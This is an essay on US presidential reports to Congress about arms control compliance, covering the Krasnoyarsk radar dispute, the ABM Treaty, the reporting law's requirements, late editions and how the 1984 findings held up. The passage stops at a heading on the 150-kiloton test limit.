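# Arms control compliance reports to Congress and the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute

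## The treaties and how compliance was judged before 1984

In July 1983 American analysts studying satellite photographs found a very large radar under construction at Abalakovo, near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret National Photographic Interpretation Center study that the CIA has since released in part, placed the site about 760 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and estimated that work had started two to two and a half years earlier. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay in spotting it to cloud and the long Arctic night.

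The Krasnoyarsk radar's location was a problem because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (the ABM Treaty) to put new early-warning radars, which detect incoming missiles, only on the edges of their territory and facing outward. By 1983, members of Congress had argued for almost ten years about whether the Soviet Union kept its arms control agreements. Much of that argument concerned classified evidence about radio signals and missile dimensions, but the radar was a building whose receiver alone would stand 86 metres high. Newspapers had reported on it by 27 July. On 5 August the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), in which it complained that the Reagan administration was keeping silent and that Congress was ignoring the signs.

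In its arms control legislation for fiscal year 1984, Congress then required the President to report on whether the Soviet Union was complying with its existing agreements (White House, 1984). Ronald Reagan sent the report in January 1984. It was the first of the compliance reports, in which US law requires the President to tell Congress whether the United States and other countries keep their arms control commitments.

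### The bargain in the ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. Two rivals could both have reason to do without one. A country that could shield its whole territory might strike first, destroy most of the other side's missiles in their silos, and count on its defences to stop the few that survived. The other country, expecting this, would want many more missiles so that enough would get through, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire early.

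In Article I of the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend its national territory against ballistic missiles and not to "provide a base for such a defense". This was meant to leave each country's retaliatory missiles able to reach the other, according to the official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The preamble states that the parties expected the limits to slow the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war.

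The permitted defences were small enough to overwhelm. Each side could initially have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). *Soviet ABM Breakout*, a press article from soon after the radar's detection, pointed out that 101 warheads would saturate 100 launchers. The United States gave up its one site. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, but its designers had planned for an attack by only six to eight missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002).

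American officials worried about breakout, meaning quiet preparation under the treaty followed by a rush past its limits before the other side could respond. Howard Stoertz, the senior US intelligence officer for strategic forces, described the problem to senators in a secret hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee soon published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The Soviets had taken seven to nine years to build the Moscow system, but were now developing one with launch sites that crews could install in about six months. Stoertz read this as insurance in case the treaty collapsed, a fairly mild interpretation. But if launch sites took only months, the large radars would take the longest to build. The photographic analysts expected the exterior of the radar at Abalakovo to be complete by 1986, some five years after work began. A government that wanted a nationwide defence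 quickly would already need such radars in place for battle management, which means directing interceptors against incoming warheads. The analysts, however, thought the Abalakovo radar was for early warning.

### The other agreements in dispute

The ABM Treaty's companion, the 1972 Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Together the two are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The two sides signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each side to a combined total of 2,250 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but the United States never ratified it.

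A country that has signed a treaty and still means to ratify it is legally obliged not to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". In 1981 the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II, and from then on, in the administration's view, both sides observed its terms only as a political commitment. On that view, the same Soviet practice could violate international law in 1980 but only a political commitment in 1982. The American commitment lasted until May 1986, when, according to the Office of the Historian, Reagan announced that he would no longer keep to it.

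The two sides signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 but had not ratified it by 1984. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Because nobody can predict a yield exactly, the parties agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was in force for both countries. It banned developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological agents and toxins, except in small quantities for peaceful purposes such as vaccines and other protection. It also banned weapons for delivering them.

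### Seeing a silo and knowing what it is for

Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party keeps an agreement. Compliance is whether the party's conduct meets its obligations. A dispute from 1973 shows the difference. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and early in 1973 the Soviet Union began digging new silos. American satellites could detect the silos but not what would go inside them. If they were for missiles, the Soviet Union was violating the agreement. Moscow said they were underground launch-control posts, which the agreement allowed.

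*SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), a Defense Department paper that the White House aide James Connor passed on with the President's approval, reports that as more intelligence came in, Washington concluded that the silos were probably control posts. It kept the question open because nothing in their design would clearly stop the Soviets from converting them later. This process of verification took years. Soviet compliance, however, depended on what the silos were, whatever Washington concluded about them, so a country could look guilty while complying or cheat without being noticed.

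The evidence came almost entirely from national technical means, the satellites and other sensors of its own that a country uses to watch the other side from outside its territory. In the ABM Treaty, each party promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately hide things from them. Reliance on satellites also shaped what the agreements limited. Sidney Graybeal, who led the US side of the treaty's consultative body from 1973 to 1976, told the senators in 1979 that American planners had moved from limiting missiles to limiting launchers in about 1966 because launchers were easier to watch. Satellites could observe a fixed silo but not a missile stored in a shed.

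Graybeal also distinguished between US intelligence agencies, which reported what the Soviets were doing, and US policy officials, who decided whether to call it a violation and what to do next.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Those officials normally challenged the Soviet Union in the Standing Consultative Commission, the US-Soviet body that the ABM Treaty created to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It began meeting in Geneva in the spring of 1973 and held at least two sessions a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They could ask questions, exchange information and draft procedures, but the commission could not impose sanctions. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

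The government also decided privately which compliance issues to raise in Geneva. According to the Defense Department paper, only a few officials in each agency saw the intelligence. A working group decided whether it raised a compliance question, and important or disputed cases went to a cabinet-level panel. The President made the final decision on whether to raise an issue. Congress had no part in this process, and Graybeal suggested in 1979 that the government consider when and how congressional committees might be involved.

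The commission did get results in a dispute over a Soviet radar. In 1973 American sensors picked up a signal during Soviet missile tests that resembled the radar of the SA-5, an anti-aircraft system. The treaty forbade testing such a radar "in an ABM mode", and using one to track a ballistic missile in flight appeared to break that rule. By early 1975 US analysts were reasonably confident that the radar was an SA-5, and the American commissioner raised the issue that February. The Soviet side denied any ABM testing and said it was using the radar only as a test-range instrument, which it considered legal. The tracking stopped within weeks, and in April Washington said it was willing to close the matter.

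Still, the Defense Department paper concedes that nobody established the purpose of the tests. They might have been ordinary range work, or they might have supplied data for a weapon that could shoot down both aircraft and missiles. In the second case, the Soviets stopped only after collecting the data.

The SS-19 missile left more bitterness. In 1972 the United States wanted to keep the Soviets from replacing their light missiles with much bigger ones, but the two sides could not agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States instead issued its own statement that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as heavy. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume than the missile it replaced. The deployment did not violate anything the Soviets had signed.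 But some official explanations to Congress had suggested that the American statement would help control the problem, and Graybeal recalled being asked on Capitol Hill whether the missile broke the agreement "as presented to Congress".

Graybeal knew of only one clear violation. The commission's procedures gave the Soviets four months to dismantle old launchers when new missile submarines went to sea, and in 1976 they missed that deadline for about 41 launchers. They admitted it before the Americans could complain, and later caught up. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether this was at least a technical breach of the treaty. The CIA's witness answered that he was not a lawyer. Graybeal then said that the procedures were legally binding, though he did not believe the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than allowed.

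Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor as commissioner, told the Senate in 1979 that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or later information had removed the American concern. Similarly, the Russian arms control scholar Pavel Podvig writes in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) that most of the early problems fell into "gray" areas of the ABM Treaty, and that the two sides dealt with them by agreeing on clarifications. These accounts are good evidence that the commission could settle disputes, but weaker evidence that the Soviet Union had complied all along, since a practice that stops under questioning may have been a violation while it lasted.

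### Why the critics in Congress were not satisfied

Buchheim defended the secrecy with some unease. He said Soviet officials would tolerate almost any accusation in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same accusations in public. Graybeal added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders announced that the agreements were failing.

The executive branch told several congressional committees about the specific understandings reached in Geneva, and in July 1979 it prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a top-secret account of every compliance question either side had raised. But senators could not use any of this information in public. Charles Percy, a Republican who was trying to decide about SALT II, said that members had to form a judgment and then "try to convince our constituents that we are convinced".

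Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense, accused the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of violating their treaties "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously." Percy said an earlier Laird article there had sold 25 million copies. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts considerably. The administration's public reply was an 18-page report that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to the Foreign Relations Committee in February 1978. The report conceded that Moscow had exploited the loopholes, but it found no clear-cut violation. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article, pointed out that Vance had drawn largely on the "supersecret" proceedings in Geneva, so readers had to take much of the report on trust.

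Other complaints were about substance. In the 1979 hearing, Senator John Glenn several times raised the American statements that the Soviets had ignored, and said he had been waiting more than five weeks for the administration to certify a list of them. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, later told the Los Angeles Times that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, when "the problem is violations". He thought the Carter administration had resolved its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had already done. This criticism is overstated for the SA-5, since the tracking stopped, but is stronger for the SS-19, which SALT II eventually used as the upper limit for new light missiles.

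### Reagan's verification committee

Reagan acted to tighten the process inside the executive branch before the radar was discovered and before Congress legislated. On 10 November 1982 he signed a directive, *Establishment of National Security Council Arms Control Verification Committee* (1982), which noted that past allegations of violations had proved "unusually complex and difficult to resolve". The national security adviser chaired the new committee, which also included senior representatives of the State and Defense Departments, the Director of Central Intelligence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

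The committee was to monitor compliance with all arms control agreements continuously and work out strategies for dealing with problems. Its first tasks included a full review of current compliance questions, especially those about SALT, nuclear testing, and chemical and biological warfare. Reagan also wanted a permanent "Red Team" to think like Soviet planners and work out how Moscow might evade an agreement.

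Under the directive, Congress would continue to receive periodic reports on how well agreements could be verified, as an existing law required. The committee's compliance reports would go to the National Security Council and the President.

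## What the law makes the President report, and how the duty has been carried out

Reagan's 1982 directive kept judgments about Soviet compliance inside the executive branch, but a year later Congress asked to see them. The White House quoted one sentence from the fiscal 1984 legislation, in which Congress asked for a single report on Soviet "compliance or noncompliance". That sentence did not cover U.S. compliance.

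According to the White House, many members of Congress had expressed serious concerns about Soviet conduct. The requested report also gave members official conclusions they could repeat to constituents, which eased the difficulty Senator Percy had raised in 1979.

The administration interpreted the request broadly. Its January 1984 report covered the unratified SALT II and Threshold Test Ban treaties. It also covered the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political commitment under which the signatories were to give notice of large military exercises. Congress did not add political commitments to the reporting law until 1999.

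### From one report to an annual duty

Later in 1984, members of Congress amended the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 1985 to call for more reports on compliance. They also demanded a study of Soviet conduct since 1958 by the General Advisory Committee, an independent panel that advised the President on arms control. In an October letter (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan sent Congress an unclassified summary of the study and gave the full version only to the two intelligence committees.

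Two laws then made the reporting regular. In August 1985, Public Law 99-93 added a section to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act on reports about adherence to arms control agreements. In November, Public Law 99-145 required an annual report on Soviet compliance. Reagan (1985) submitted the report required by the November law on December 23, in classified and unclassified versions, and offered Congress classified briefings early in 1986. He expected the detailed classified version to be the most helpful to members in understanding the violations.

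The two duties overlapped. The legislative notes in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the title on foreign affairs, show that Congress repealed the requirement for a report on the Soviet Union in December 1993, two years after that country dissolved. In April 1994 Congress replaced the other 1985 requirement with a new annual report on American policy and on the conduct of all countries with arms control obligations. That provision, much amended, is now section 2593a of title 22.

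### Who writes the report and who must agree to it

The Secretary of State prepares the report, and the President submits it. The law requires the concurrence of the Director of Central Intelligence, a role that has since passed to the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but does not need their agreement.

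Under the 1994 version, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote the report and only had to consult the intelligence chief and others, so the intelligence chief had less power. Congress changed this in 1998, when it moved the agency's work into the State Department.

The concurrence requirement gives the intelligence chief something close to a veto, at least formally. The present law broadly keeps Graybeal's division between intelligence agencies and policy officials, but State Department officials should no longer be able to send Congress a factual account that the intelligence chief rejects. The statute has no procedure for settling a deadlock.

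In 1998 Congress added another safeguard by requiring the report to summarise in detail, at least in its classified annexes, what the intelligence agencies found and concluded about possible noncompliance. A committee member with access can compare those conclusions with the State Department's finding and ask about any difference. This is probably the law's best protection against findings shaped by politics, although it works only if members read the annexes.

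The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability leads the day-to-day work on the compliance report, according to the April 2025 edition of *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*. The bureau supplied the policy and legal judgment and took its facts from the intelligence agencies and contacts with other governments.

Until 2013 the report went to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Congress then widened the list to six committees, covering foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence in each chamber.

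### What the report has to cover

Section 2593a first requires the administration to set out its arms control objectives for the coming year in detail and describe the state of any negotiations. The 2025 edition has no chapter on either subject, and its introduction describes the annual duty only as a report on adherence and compliance. An administration could cover policy in a classified annex or a separate document, but the public edition covers only whether countries kept their agreements.

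The law next requires a detailed assessment of whether the United States met its own obligations, how each agency makes sure that it does, and which national security programmes bear directly on the question. It also requires a compilation of the substantive questions raised during the year and any corrective action taken.

The U.S. State Department devoted four pages of the 2025 edition to U.S. compliance and concluded that the United States had met all its obligations. It added that whenever another country formally raised a "legitimate compliance concern", the United States reviewed the matter and confirmed that it was in compliance. The chapter does not list these concerns or name the countries that raised them, so readers cannot tell how many complaints there were or which ones American officials dismissed as illegitimate.

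The entry on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows why self-assessment is hard. From 2023 the United States withheld data updates, notifications and missile test data that the treaty required, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department considered these steps lawful countermeasures to Russian violations because the United States had given notice and kept them proportionate and reversible. It also stressed that American forces stayed within the treaty's central limits. This legal position may well be sound, but the United States was judging its own conduct.

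For every agreement on which there are questions about another country's compliance, the law requires three further things:

- a description of each significant issue and of the efforts to resolve it with the other country
- an assessment of any damage to American security and other interests
- recommendations for repairing the damage and reducing compliance problems.

The country entries in the 2025 edition follow a standard form that fits the first of these requirements well. Each opens with a finding, describes and analyses the conduct behind it, and sets out how the United States has responded. The entries give less attention to damage. The one on North Korea covers reactor operations, uranium enrichment, preparations for a nuclear test and several rounds of sanctions, but it does not separately assess the harm to the United States. The State Department said in the introduction that it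 continued to assess the national security implications of other countries' conduct. If those assessments reached Congress, they were probably in the annexes.

A separate paragraph of the law, dating from 1994, covers nuclear proliferation. When foreign governments break binding commitments to the United States on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, the President must assess the military significance of all the violations taken together, state American policy on them, and describe what he has done or proposes to do. If two consecutive reports find that the same country has broken its binding nonproliferation commitments, the second must assess what actions are necessary to "compensate for such violations". The drafters evidently did not want the reports to repeat the same finding each year without a response.

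In 1999 Congress amended the law to keep unresolved compliance questions from being dropped from the reports. The President must now identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance with their agreements with the United States, in unclassified form as far as practicable. Each significant question from an earlier report, going back to 1995, must stay in later reports until the administration has resolved it and explained the resolution to Congress in detail. The amendments also extended the assessment of other nations to cover political commitments, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which member states limit exports of missile technology.

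It is difficult for outsiders to check whether this continuing duty is being met. For example, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) had entries for Azerbaijan and Belarus under the Vienna Document, a set of European commitments to exchange military information and allow visits. The 2025 edition has neither entry. The administration may have resolved those issues, judged them too minor to repeat, or moved them to an annex. The law allows both unclassified and classified parts, and the State Department says some findings and the evidence for them may appear only in annexes marked secret or top secret.

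A 2014 law also covers cases that come up between reports. If the Secretary of Defense finds substantial reason to believe that foreign activity not covered in the latest report poses a significant threat and may be inconsistent with an arms control treaty, the Secretary must notify the President. The President then refers the case to the Secretary of State for a review by several agencies, and Congress must receive the result within 60 days of the referral.

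### What happens if the President misses the deadline

In 2002, Congress moved the report's due date from 31 January to 15 April. In 2013, it also required the President to brief the committees on the latest report by 15 May each year. In 2015, it dropped the briefing and instead required the Director of National Intelligence to send the committees an assessment by 15 June if the President has not submitted the report by 15 April.

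The substitute is narrower than the report it replaces. It covers other nations' adherence, including cases in which a country has "behaved inconsistently" with its obligations, but it need not assess American conduct, measure damage or recommend a response. It also requires an intelligence official to answer a question that Graybeal had reserved for policy officials, which may be why the wording avoids the term "violation".

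Still, the substitute report gave administrations less reason to delay. Previously, an administration could avoid an awkward finding by holding back its report. Since 2015, if the report misses its deadline, the intelligence agencies have to provide an account that is unclassified apart from any annex.

### Measures against people who helped a violation

Until December 2016, the reporting law attached no penalty to a finding. Congress then passed what is now section 2593e, which uses the annual report to start a sanctions process.

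The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of the Treasury to send Congress a list of people and companies within 30 days of the report's submission. The list covers citizens, residents and companies of a country that the report found not to be in full compliance, if credible information shows that they contributed to the conduct behind that finding. It also covers anyone who gave them material support. Federal agencies may not sign, renew or extend contracts to buy goods or services from anyone on the list. Companies bidding for federal work must certify that they did not take part in such activity, and a false certification can exclude them from contracts for at least two years.

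The President may waive the ban for someone who did not knowingly take part and has stopped or made a verifiable promise to stop, if the waiver serves national security. He may also waive it to protect intelligence sources. He can delay it for 120 days while he consults the foreign government, and for another 120 if that government is acting against the people concerned. The law exempts any country that the Director of National Intelligence considers a close intelligence partner, regardless of what that country did.

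The penalty is modest. Losing the right to sell to the Pentagon would not affect a North Korean centrifuge workshop, which makes no such sales. The ban matters more to a foreign manufacturer or bank that does business with the American government and also deals with a weapons programme.

The larger effect may be on how officials word the report. The process starts only when the President or Secretary of State determines that a country is not in full compliance. The State Department uses "compliance concern" when officials have reason for suspicion but have made no determination. As the two provisions are worded, the choice between "violation" and "concern" therefore also decides whether the Treasury has to look for contributors. Officials who want to protect relations with another country then have one more reason to choose "concern".

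The 30 days start when the President submits the annual report, and the intelligence director's substitute contains no determination by the President or the Secretary of State. A missed report would therefore seem to produce no new list. It could also prolong existing bans, since one way a ban can end is through a later annual report that no longer finds the country in breach.

### Late editions

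The executive branch has often missed the deadline. An edition praising Libya for giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, probably the 2005 one, came out on 30 August, according to DefenceTalk's *State Department Issues Report Card on Weapons Agreements*. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's notice of the 2010 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2010), is dated 29 July. The next late examples are from August 2012 and July 2014.

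These are the dates when the public could read the reports, and the committees may have received them sooner. But gaps of three or four months suggest that the reports were late. Congress acted as though they were late when it wrote the substitute into law in 2015.

At first, the threat of a substitute did not produce full reports on time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* dates the 2019 compliance report to August. In April 2020 the administration released only an executive summary of its findings, according to *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020), which appeared two days after the deadline. Officials reportedly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for the delay to the full text. A summary fits poorly with a statute that repeatedly calls for "detailed" assessments, though the statute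 sets no minimum length for a report.

Recent editions have been more punctual. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions all appeared in April. Inside Defense's *Key Issues GAO on F-35 SLCM-N program office PrSM funding* quoted the 2024 edition. The 2025 edition gives only the month, so it does not show whether it reached Congress by April 15.

The State Department has also been slow to meet other reporting duties, not just those for compliance findings, where diplomatic embarrassment might explain the delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined a separate requirement to tell Congress about new international commitments. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the department reported nearly a third of them late between October 2023 and March 2025. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after it was concluded.

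### Complaints of vagueness and of blame without evidence

Heritage Foundation analysts Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, criticized the 2012 edition as ambiguous because it contained very few firm conclusions about whether countries were doing what their treaties prohibited. They argued that Congress should demand reports that meet the standard of the 2005 edition, which was about three times as long.

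On 3 August 2012 James Miller, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, wrote to Congressman Michael Turner about the risk that Russian individuals and organisations might help Iran's missile programme, and said that the compliance report would contain further information. According to Spring and Dodge, the report did not mention the subject. They also complained that it left out possible Russian violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The July 2014 edition did find Russia in violation of that treaty over a cruise missile, although not necessarily the one that Spring and Dodge had read about in the Russian press.

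Other parts of their criticism are weaker. They faulted the State Department for calling it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention, but they suggested that American satellites and other intelligence resources were not good enough to support conclusions. If so, "unclear" was the accurate finding, and a longer report would not have made it firmer. They also cited Krasnoyarsk as a violation that Washington had ignored or tolerated, although the government had publicly called the radar an almost certain violation in 1984. Some of what they wanted, such as an admission that American "nuclear weapons inferiority is destabilizing", was a change of policy.

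Under the first Trump administration, critics on the other side of the debate complained that the report was too ready to accuse. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), filed among the group's fact sheets on diplomacy with Iran, tracked the wording officials had added since the 2018 edition. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized what was apparently the full 2020 edition for assigning blame while offering little evidence. The article connected the report with the administration's retreat from arms control, including its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory.

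Changes in a report's wording may reflect new evidence or a new political position, and the unclassified text seldom shows which. Readers who distrust arms control may then suspect the administration of hiding violations, and its critics may suspect it of inventing them. The classified annexes could settle some of these arguments for committee members, but for other readers the report is most persuasive where the evidence is already public.

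### The 2025 edition

The 2025 edition has 51 pages and covers events in 2024. In the introduction, the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, pointed out that these events happened under its predecessor. It added that it would continue to assess compliance "taking into account this Administration's approach" to arms control. This qualification is strange, because a new President can decide which issues to pursue and how hard, but his taking office does not change another country's obligations.

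Much of the nuclear chapter concerns the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The State Department found that Iran had not manufactured a nuclear weapon in 2024. But it found Iran in violation of the treaty's safeguards article because Iran had not cooperated fully with an investigation into possible undeclared nuclear material or supplied early design information for new facilities.

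Iran also held 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, for which the State Department saw no credible peaceful purpose. The department acknowledged that producing enriched uranium did not by itself break the treaty. The stockpile shortened the time Iran would need to make a weapon, but the department's policy is not to issue findings that relate solely to possible future violations. This part of the report is relatively easy to check, because the quantities and most of the unanswered questions come from the IAEA.

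Syria remained in violation, even after Bashar al-Assad left power in December 2024, for failing to declare a reactor at al-Kibar that was destroyed in 2007. North Korea remained in violation of its IAEA safeguards obligations. The available evidence did not support a finding that Burma was in violation, but the United States was still concerned about its past nuclear work. The Burma entry refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details. It reports no new concerns or analysis, so it seems to be included because the old questions are still open.

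The State Department referred readers to a separate, attached report on Russia's conduct under New START. The Senate had required that report as a condition of approving the treaty. The edition also repeated an accusation that Russia had broken its commitments by conducting nuclear tests, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

It made no such charge against China. But on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. The Arms Control Association called this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban treaty. The 2019 compliance report had raised only "concerns" about Chinese activities related to testing.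 Soon after the speech, The War Zone noted that Washington had given no further details and that it was unclear when officials had reached their conclusion. An administration can therefore make a serious accusation without first putting it through the process the law requires for the annual report.

### The reorganised bureau and the 2026 edition

By then the bureau that had led work on the 2025 edition no longer existed. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March that a reorganisation in July 2025 had merged it with the nonproliferation bureau. He said that the two had often been "at odds with each other" and that the new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation had aligned their work.

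It is uncertain whether the merger helps the compliance report. One bureau can settle a disagreement faster than two, but separate offices that disagree can also expose a weak finding before it reaches Congress. A bureau that negotiates with a country also has reasons to judge it leniently. DiNanno credited the merged bureau with new civil nuclear agreements, tighter visa vetting and more than 100 diplomatic protests aimed at stopping shipments for illicit missile programmes, but he did not list the compliance report among its achievements.

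Changes in the responsible bureau's name suggest a longer shift in priorities, though names are weak evidence. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation issued the report in 2010, and by about 2020 the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance had the task. Neither the 2025 bureau nor its successor has "verification" or "compliance" in its name. The compliance report is now one of many products that officials in the merged bureau handle.

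The next edition was due on 15 April 2026 and should have covered 2025, the last full year of New START, which expired in February 2026. The State Department does not appear to have published it by early October. The President may still have submitted it, because section 2593a requires him to send an unclassified report to six committees but does not require anyone to publish it. If he missed the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence had to send the same committees a substitute by 15 June.

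## How findings are graded, and how those of 1984 held up

A finding is the US government's formal conclusion on one issue in a compliance report. It combines two judgments: how sure officials are that the other country broke a rule, and whether that rule was legally binding. The January 1984 report contained findings on seven issues, and enough evidence has come out since to check most of them. The certainty officials expressed was a poor guide to which findings would hold up. They expressed no doubt about one charge that was later discredited, but some doubt about the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union eventually admitted was a violation.

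### How sure, and what kind of duty

The strongest grade was a plain "violation". Below it, the White House used "almost certainly", "probable" and "likely", without defining these words or attaching percentages. Officials seem to have reserved "likely" for the weakest case, although it means much the same as "probable" in ordinary English. They called the evidence for the two "probable" violations "somewhat ambiguous" and the evidence for the one "likely" violation "ambiguous".

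In 1984, officials could describe evidence as ambiguous and still make an accusation. By 1987, they also had terms for cases in which they made none. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret directive containing that year's findings, Reagan called the Soviet ability to reload ABM launchers quickly an "ambiguous situation". He judged the evidence about newer anti-aircraft missiles insufficient to assess compliance, and he called ABM components that crews could set up at lightly prepared sites a "potential violation".

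The second scale separates legal obligations from political commitments. Officials considered SALT II a legal obligation until 1981, when Washington ruled out ratification, and a political commitment after that. Neither side had renounced the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, so officials considered both still legally bound not to defeat its purpose, almost ten years after signing it.

| Issue | Certainty, as worded in January 1984 | Kind of duty |
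|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and toxin weapons | "repeatedly violated" | Legal |
| Notice of the Zapad-81 military exercise | "violated" | Political |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | "almost certainly constitutes a violation" | Legal |
| Encryption of missile test data | "a violation" | Legal before 1981, political afterwards |
| SS-X-25 missile as a second new type | "a probable violation" | Political |
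| SS-X-25 warhead weight, if the missile was not a new type | "would be a violation" | Political |
| SS-16 missile deployment | "a probable violation" | Legal before 1981, political afterwards |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "a likely violation" | Legal |

The public grades matched the private ones. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1984), a secret directive that Reagan signed nine days before he sent the report to Congress, has nearly the same wording as the report on all seven issues. Officials apparently did not exaggerate their judgments for Congress, so any wrong finding was a mistake they had already made in private.

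### Biological weapons and yellow rain

In the first finding in the table, officials accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme and of having helped to produce, supply and use toxins and other chemical agents in Laos, Kampuchea (now Cambodia) and Afghanistan. They put both accusations into a single sentence and gave both the top grade.

The 1984 finding that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme was correct. In April 1979 anthrax had killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By 1987 the administration considered its case stronger, because it had seen continued activity at suspect facilities and had reports of research on new kinds of agents. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme,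 defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. In 1992 Russia's President, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and that the offensive programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1994 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

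The other accusation became known as "yellow rain". Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that sickened or killed people. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. American officials relied on the refugees' accounts and on a few samples in which laboratories had found the toxins. US Army and British government laboratories later tested many more samples without finding the toxins.

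Scientists who examined the yellow spots under a microscope found that they were mostly pollen. Many of the grains were hollow, as pollen grains are after bees have digested them. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a specialist in bee behaviour, proposed that the spots were the faeces of wild Asian honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers to defecate in flight. In 1984 the two scientists went to Thailand and were caught in such a shower, which left spots that looked like the samples.

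Bees do not explain every illness or death that the refugees described, and some analysts still defend the American charge, so it is fairer to call it unproven than false. But an unqualified finding of "violation" was much too strong to base on a handful of positive samples that other laboratories could not match.

In his 1987 directive, Reagan acknowledged that there had been no confirmed attacks in 1986 and that several studies of continuing reports had "no positive results", but he concluded that there was "no basis for amending" the earlier finding. This reasoning made the finding very hard to correct, because even several years without a confirmed attack did not count against it.

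Combining the two accusations was also a mistake. It gave readers who came to doubt yellow rain a reason to doubt the weapons programme too, although the evidence for the programme was separate and much better.

### The scientists' objections

In March 1984 the analysts John Pike and Jonathan Rich reviewed five of the seven topics in the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). They left chemical and biological weapons and the Helsinki Final Act for a later issue of the journal.

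Pike and Rich expected the Soviet Union to keep exploiting loopholes, as it was already doing with its missile tests, but they argued that the treaty rules were often too vague, or the evidence too thin, to prove a violation. They also argued that most of the charges would matter little even if true. If SALT II collapsed, the Soviet Union could add far more missiles than it could by stretching the treaty's rules. They found it awkward for Washington to accuse Moscow of breaking two treaties that the United States had refused to ratify.

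### The 150-kiloton limit

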